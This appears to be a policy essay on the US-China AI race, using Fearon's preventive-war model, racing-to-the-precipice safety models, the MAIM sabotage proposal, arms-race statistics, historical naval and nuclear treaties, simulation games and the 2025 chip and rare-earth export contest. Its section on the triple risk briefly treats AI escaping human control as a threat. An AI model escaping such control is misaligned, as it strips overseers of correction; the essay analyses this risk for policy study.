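In an AI race without an endpoint, power shifts a little with each new model, and the follower can hope to regain some of it with its next one. A race to a decisive prize is more like the single drop of 0.40. If both governments believe that the first superintelligence will let its owner dictate terms, the one that is behind may think it has only months left to act. A race that both sides believe has an endpoint can therefore be more dangerous than one without, even if they are wrong.

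The government that is behind can do better by attacking even if it isn't certain that the drop of 0.40 will come. Suppose, in the same example, that the drop will happen either in the next period or not at all. Waiting is then worth 1 now, plus 0.9 × 3 if the drop doesn't come and nothing more if it does. The government does better to attack if it puts the chance of the drop above about 26%.

The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument in this way and concludes that the risk of war is significant in the period before one state develops superintelligence. This conclusion follows if the leading state is close to superintelligence and other states know it. Experts disagree about whether AI could provide such a decisive advantage, but whether the weaker government launches a preventive attack depends on what it believes.

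American officials have given Beijing some reason to believe that losing the AI race would greatly weaken China. President Trump has said that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and his treasury secretary has said that nothing else would matter if China won. Since September 2026 the US government has also called ordinary AI "super intelligence". Each of these statements could raise a foreign government's estimate of how much power it is about to lose, even if the technology stays the same.

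*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could lower that estimate by committing itself not to trample its adversaries, even if it gained a decisive advantage. The paper acknowledges that this would be hard if adversaries were already very confident that the United States would gain such power and abuse it. It presents the more likely case, in which they are unsure, as more promising. In the example above, American promises would only need to bring China's estimate of the chance of the drop below 26%.

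But a state can break its promises once it has become strong enough. Fearon describes a more solid remedy, in which the rising state gives away some of the sources of its new strength. In classical European diplomacy, a state that gained territory was expected to let others make compensating gains. Sales of advanced American chips to China might have a similar effect by reducing the coming shift in power. American officials have defended the sales as a way to hold market share. Keeping the peace is a separate argument for the sales, though it would appeal least to those who want the largest possible lead.

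The risk of conflict also depends on how well each side can see what the other is doing. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains a result by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro. If a state's military investments were fully visible and took time to pay off, a rival could deter them by threatening to attack before they paid off. Preventive war therefore requires some uncertainty about what the rising state is doing. AI development creates a lot of this uncertainty, because a foreign government can watch a huge data centre being built but can't see from the outside whether the company inside has found a much better way to train its models.

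### Cutting safety to come first

A race to a finish line can also end in disaster without a war. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this danger in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how much care to take, but taking care slows the team down. The team with the highest skill minus care wins. The winner's level of care, from 0 to 1, is the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster.

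The teams differ in how much they would mind losing. A team with an enmity of 0 is as happy for a rival to build safe AI as to build it itself, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

When two teams know each other's skill, the follower can win only by taking less care than the leader, by at least the size of the leader's advantage, and it will do so only if it prefers the extra danger to losing. The most care the leader can take without provoking the follower is its advantage divided by the enmity. With an advantage of 0.2 and full enmity, the leader takes a care level of 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If the enmity is 0.5, the chance falls to 60%, and at 0.2 or less it is zero.

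In this model, a large lead makes the winner more careful, which supports Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that the United States could use part of a healthy lead to work on safety. But less hostility between the sides also makes the winner more careful, whichever side is ahead.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that the danger can increase when teams know more about each other's abilities. A leader that knows its rival is close behind also knows that taking much care could lose it the race. Openness could therefore make a careless release more likely, while reducing the chance of a preventive attack. Governments that want to share information would do better to start with safety methods than with how far along their best models are.

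The model assumes a single finish, after which nobody races. Without a finish, no team has to risk everything on one release, but the teams never reach a point where they can stop taking risks. If every round carried a 1% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 50 rounds would be about 39%. The model also assumes that safety always slows teams down. Testing before a release often does, but customers may avoid AI they can't rely on.

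### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a way to stop any country from decisively winning the AI race. The proposal is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If every government expected its rivals to sabotage a bid for sole control of superintelligence, none would make one. The sabotage might begin with spying and hidden cyberattacks on a training run, and escalate to attacks on power supplies or data centres.

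In Fearon's model, MAIM gives the weaker side an option that would harm it less than war. This could make conflict less or more likely. If the leading state can see the threat coming, it may hold back, as in Debs and Monteiro's argument. But when attacking does the attacker less harm, a smaller loss of power is enough to make an attack worthwhile. In the example, the smallest single drop that triggers an attack falls from about 0.08 to about 0.06 if attacking does the attacker no harm. The model fits only roughly, because sabotage just delays a rival, whereas Fearon's wars settle the dispute for good. States that relied on sabotage would have to keep it up for as long as anyone might build superintelligence, so MAIM would replace the endless race with monitoring that also has no endpoint.

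Critics doubt that mutual sabotage would work. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney called their reply *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute set out changes the plan would need to meet the conditions for deterrence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites both and adds that cyberattacks might not be enough to stop a rival's programme, and that the most important data centres belong to countries with nuclear weapons.

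There is also no obvious moment to act. A nuclear missile launch is hard to mistake for anything else, but a training run that will produce a superintelligence may look much like one that will produce a slightly better chatbot, at least until it is too late to stop it. A government might therefore sabotage a harmless project out of nervousness or miss a dangerous one out of caution.

MAIM could also reward whoever strikes first. Fearon compares this problem to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace but can't safely turn their backs on each other. If a first cyberattack could disable the other side's ability to respond in kind, each government would have a reason to move early in a crisis. Fearon doubts that such fears cause wars on their own, but he thinks they leave less room for a deal when something else has already gone wrong.

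### Three risks in one race

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* combines these dangers into an argument against racing. A country that races to superintelligence could lose to its rival or provoke a war. The AI could also escape human control, in which case no country would win.

The argument about war is the most tentative of the three. The paper suggests that a government might accept some danger of nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself. Its precedent is the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States took a similar gamble. Taiwan's large role in chipmaking adds to the danger because the island's status is already a possible cause of war. But politicians have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a country attacking a nuclear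 power over research that looks harmless.

AI could also lead to war even if nobody believes the race has a finish line. Faster military AI leaves leaders less time to decide in a crisis. A country that is falling behind might be tempted to let machines decide when to launch nuclear weapons, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Hidden cyberattacks could leave one side much weaker than it realised, so that both sides entered a war expecting to win. An endless race would increase these risks every year, and Fearon's eight harmless drops don't account for that.

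The paper treats loss of control as the most serious risk. A race leaves less time for safety research and makes it harder for the two countries to work together on it. The paper quotes a warning by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that officials could come to "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" if falling behind seemed unacceptable. In Armstrong's model, those officials would have an enmity close to 1. If several projects can build superintelligence and one reckless project is enough to cause a loss of control, the least cautious project may determine what happens to everyone.

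This argument depends on superintelligence being possible and hard to control. If AI improves gradually and stays manageable, the third risk mostly disappears, and the second shrinks to the ordinary dangers of an arms race. The paper also points out that a government that thinks superintelligence is a fantasy has no reason to start a war over it, but also no reason to take precautions.

If governments did take the danger seriously, they would be much less eager to reach the finish line. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest alone could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that countries could start with an easier step, sharing what they learn about keeping AI under control. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of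 nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too.

The American government currently describes AI competition in a way that combines the dangers of both kinds of race. It sets no lead at which either side could relax, yet it describes the prize as decisive. It could reduce the first danger by naming the lead it needs. To reduce the second, it would also have to convince Beijing that it would not use that lead to dictate terms, and Fearon's model shows why Beijing would find that hard to believe.

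## What history and simulations show about races and conflict

Fearon's model explains how a shift in power could lead to war, but not how often races end in war. To try to find out, political scientists usually take a list of disputes in which one country threatened or used force against another, check whether both had been arming quickly beforehand, and count how many of the disputes became wars.

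### Counting arms races and wars

Michael Wallace started a long argument in 1979 when he reported that disputes between countries in an arms race nearly always ended in war. Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, could not reproduce this result with disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1970. Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, repeated the test with several measures of an arms race and several lists of disputes. Her row in the table shows one of those combinations.

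| Study | Disputes after an arms race | Of these, became wars | Other disputes | Of these, became wars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 28 | 23 (82%) | 71 | 3 (4%) |
| Diehl | 12 | 3 (25%) | 74 | 10 (14%) |
| Sample | 53 | 14 (26%) | 204 | 17 (8%) |

Wallace's critics pointed out that he never published his arms-race scores, so nobody could check them, and that his formula could count a build-up by one country as a race between two. They also objected that he split the world wars into separate wars, one for each pair of enemies. If ten pairs of countries go to war in 1914 for the same reason, this method counts ten wars that all seem to confirm the theory.

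In Diehl's figures, disputes that followed a race still led to war more often than other disputes, but there were only 12 of them. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about three times in ten. Ten of the 13 wars he studied began without a race.

Sample had more data. Of her 257 disputes, 31 (12%) became wars. If races had no connection with war, about 6 of the 53 disputes that followed a race would have become wars, but 14 did. Chance would produce a gap that large only about three times in 10,000. She found a positive link between races and war with every measure and every list, and it remained when she removed the disputed pairs from the world wars. Many of the disputes that Wallace and Diehl had counted as peaceful were between countries that fought each other within five years.

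Sample's result is the most reliable of the three. In her data, disputes that followed an arms race were about three times as likely to become wars, though nearly three quarters of them still ended without war.

### Why the link may not be a cause

Two countries that claim the same province may arm because of the province and later fight over it. The arms race would then predict the war without causing it. A government that has already decided to invade will also buy weapons first. In *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) replied to Sample that researchers still had to work out whether the link between arms races and war was direct, indirect or spurious, meaning that something else produces both.

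Researchers can partly test this by taking existing hostility into account. Rider, Findley and Diehl did so in 2011 and found that the danger was clearest between rivals in a long series of disputes. In 2012 Sample found the link among both rivals and non-rivals in data from 1816 to 2001. The disagreement matters less for the United States and China, which were rivals well before they competed over AI.

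Lists of disputes would also miss any arms race that frightened both sides into avoiding disputes altogether. Suppose that 100 pairs of countries race and 100 pairs don't. The racing pairs have 10 disputes, of which 3 become wars, and the others have 40 disputes, of which 4 become wars. Racing looks three times as dangerous if we compare the share of disputes that become wars (30% against 10%), but slightly safer if we compare the number of wars per 100 pairs (3 against 4).

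In *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005) identified arms races between long-standing rivals from 1816 to 1993, whether or not a dispute followed. They found that rivals in arms races had more disputes and wars than other rivals, which counts against the idea that arms races deter conflict. But only 13 of the 79 wars in the period followed an arms race, so most wars must have had other causes.

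The link may also hold only for an earlier era. In *The Outcomes of Military Buildups*, Sample (2002) found no pattern of escalation between major states after the Second World War. Nuclear weapons are an obvious explanation, but major powers have fought each other so rarely since 1945 that researchers have few cases to study. She also found that disputes over territory were much more likely than others to become wars. That finding applies more directly to the dispute over Taiwan than to AI competition, which isn't about territory.

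By contrast, *Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025) compared 161 countries over 75 years and found that higher military spending did not raise the risk of conflict in the next few years. A 12% increase in spending was associated with a 2% lower risk ten years later. This effect is small, because countries were in conflict, mostly civil war, in 26% of the years studied, and a 2% reduction from that rate is about half a percentage point. The risk fell by 3.6% in democracies but rose by 0.84% in autocracies.

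For pairs of countries, Benmelech and Monteiro found no clear effect on direct fighting. When they also counted cases in which one country helped the other's enemies, an 11% rise in the pair's joint spending was associated with a 5.3% lower risk of conflict ten years later. Governments often spend more because they expect trouble, which should make spending look more dangerous than it is, so the lack of a short-run increase in risk is fairly convincing. But the study doesn't separate races from cases in which only one country raises its budget.

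All this research measures armies, fleets and military budgets. Companies pay for most of the AI race, and a new data centre does not threaten a neighbour the way a new battleship does. The figures are therefore a better guide to what might happen if AI became mainly a military contest than to the risk today.

### How three earlier races ended

The naval race between Germany and Britain had a numerical target, which the AI race lacks. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz planned to have two German capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) for every three British ones. He hoped a fleet of this size would make Britain accept Germany as an equal world power. German laws of 1906 and 1908 set the building rate at three and then four capital ships a year. Britain responded in 1909 with a huge building programme and raised taxes to pay for it. When war began in 1914, Britain had 45 modern capital ships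 in service or under construction and Germany had 26, which was 58% of the British total rather than the 67% Tirpitz wanted.

According to 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015), clear-headed observers in both countries saw almost immediately that Britain had won, but German naval leaders struggled to admit it until 1914. Talks failed because Britain wanted to keep its superiority cheaply and Tirpitz could block any deal he disliked.

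Losing the naval race added to German leaders' panic that their country would lose its place as a world power. That panic contributed to the risks they took in July 1914, although the race did not cause the decision for war. The race had been effectively over for years by then, and the leaders were behaving much like Fearon's declining state. A clear win can be dangerous if the loser sees no tolerable future afterwards.

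After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan started building battleships again, then agreed to stop. The Washington Naval Treaty of 6 February 1922 fixed their capital-ship tonnage at a ratio of 5:5:3, and they scrapped ships to comply. President Warren Harding had used the threat of a race to get the deal. He planned to talk sweetly to the other countries first, and to tell them "God damn you, it's a race!" if they refused.

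Japanese planners had wanted 70% of American naval strength and got 60%. They accepted because the treaty also stopped the powers from expanding their island bases in much of the Pacific. An American fleet would therefore have arrived weaker at a battle near Japan, so Japan needed less strength to face it.

The treaty did not limit smaller warships, and the navies began competing in cruisers. A conference in 1927 failed to limit them. Another in 1930 succeeded, but a gunman fatally wounded the Japanese prime minister who had forced the deal through. On 15 January 1936, Japan's delegates walked out of further talks because the Americans and British would not accept equal fleets. A history from the U.S. Naval Institute says the ratios had become "measuring sticks of safety and status". Japan had accepted third place for its security but came to resent the low rank.

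The American and Soviet treaties of 1972 relied on there being a level of weaponry that both sides could regard as enough. By 1969 each could destroy the other even after a surprise attack, so more missiles added little. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences that might have upset this balance, and an Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. The agreement took effect on 3 October 1972 and was to last five years, according to NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Treaty (SALT I)*. The Aerospace Corporation (2021) describes it as "a holding action" to allow time for more talks.

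The freeze did not cover warheads, and American engineers had learned to put several on one missile, each with its own target. A country with 1,000 missiles could go from 1,000 warheads to 3,000 without breaking the agreement. Multiple warheads also revived the fear of a surprise attack, because one missile could now threaten several enemy missiles.

| Agreement | What it limited | What it left free | How long it lasted |
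|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Battleships, aircraft carriers and Pacific bases | The number of cruisers and submarines | About 14 years |
| Interim Agreement, 1972 | Missile launchers | Warheads per missile, bombers | Five years |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Missile defences | Offensive weapons | 30 years, until the United States withdrew |

The Washington treaty probably reduced the danger for about a decade. Historians generally agree that the naval limits improved relations and saved money, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, though admirals kept planning for the same Pacific war. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor less than six years after its delegates walked out. Winston Churchill, Britain's finance minister in the 1920s, thought the real limits on navies were reason and economic circumstances. If he was right, governments would have shown most of the same restraint without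 the treaty. The effect of the 1972 treaties is harder to judge, because the United States and the Soviet Union avoided a direct war before and after them.

Both limits on weapons led countries to compete on whatever the negotiators had not counted. A treaty that limited AI chips could likewise lead them to compete on better algorithms.

### The Intelligence Rising games

No AI race has ended yet, but researchers have simulated them with a role-playing game called Intelligence Rising. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what they learned from 43 sessions, played by several hundred people between September 2020 and July 2024.

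The players, usually eight to twelve, form four teams. Two play governments, normally the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. In each turn, a team picks up to two policy actions, such as a new law or a spying operation, and divides its AI research among projects. It can keep its choices secret. All the teams decide before learning what the others have done, and a facilitator then works out the results.

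The most advanced technology in the game is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Each team has a written victory condition, which real governments lack, and under some conditions everybody loses. When a team builds the most advanced AI, a dice roll helps decide whether it is safe.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report how often things happened in words, not numbers:

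- In most games, governments raced through companies that they backed. In "a large minority" they competed directly.
- Several teams often reached the most advanced AI together on the last turn, so there was no single winner.
- Races often split the teams into an American and a Chinese bloc, and the losing bloc used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI.
- Governments often negotiated near the end, but usually failed to find terms that suited both. When they did sign something in a hurry, teams often broke it.

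The third pattern is the kind of preventive attack that Fearon's model predicts. The best outcomes came when players saw the danger early, built trust over many turns and agreed on strict inspections, though even then the ending usually depended on dice rolls.

The games show how a race could go wrong much better than they show how likely that is. "Often" could mean 15 games or 30, and the facilitators filled in a written record for only 17 of the 43. The facilitators also designed the game, judged the moves and wrote the paper. Some findings follow from the rules, such as companies outpacing governments in most games, which happens partly because the designers built it in unless governments act early.

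The players were also unusual. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to, and five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI. Britain hosted 21 games and the United States seven, while eight were online and none took place in China. Players also know that the game will end by the evening, so they can attack on the last turn without facing the consequences that a real president would.

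Running the games made the facilitators more worried about a direct military conflict over AI. It also made them more willing to accept China "winning" the race, provided that an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. Such an agreement would be a post-race settlement that goes further than anything either government has offered the other.

### Chips against rare earths

The United States and China have fought a real contest with export controls. The United States restricts exports of chips and the tools for designing and making them. China restricts exports of rare earths, which are used in magnets for cars, missiles and factory machines. It refines most of the world's supply.

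| Date in 2025 | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 April | Two days after Trump announces sweeping tariffs, China starts requiring licences to export seven rare earths and magnets made with them |
| Mid-April | The United States requires licences for Nvidia's H20 chip |
| 12 May | First truce, in Geneva: both sides cut tariffs for 90 days, and China promises to lift its other countermeasures |
| Late May | The United States accuses China of holding back rare earths and restricts sales of chip-design software |
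| 10 June | Negotiators in London agree on how to carry out the truce; the software restrictions end in early July |
| 29 September | The United States extends its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it |
| 9 October | China adds more rare earths and claims control over some foreign goods that contain Chinese ones |
| 10 October | Trump threatens an extra 100% tariff and controls on software |
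| 30 October | Trump and Xi meet in South Korea, and both sides suspend their latest controls for a year |

In the autumn round, China took ten days to respond and Trump took one. Both governments backed down within the next three weeks. The steps look like the reactions Richardson described, but his equations would not have predicted the sudden stop.

The truces came about because the United States and China could each hurt the other quickly. Some carmakers ran so short of magnets in the spring that they paused production, and Chinese chip designers relied on American software. This was a little like the nuclear balance of 1972, except that neither country wants to stay dependent on the other. The United States is paying for new mines and magnet factories, and China is building its own chips. Whichever country succeeds first will have less reason to keep the truce.

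Each side's condition for stopping was that the other withdraw its latest trade measures. Neither said how advanced Chinese AI, or how large the American lead, would have to be for the controls to end. The October truce left in place the older American chip controls and China's April licensing rules.

The suspensions of October 2025 were due to expire on 10 November 2026. Ten days later, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) still described relations as a truce, but analysts saw threats to it in an unfinished tariff deal, political changes in Washington and new American curbs on AI chips in foreign data centres. When truces suspend the latest controls, both governments have a reason to keep creating new controls to trade away.
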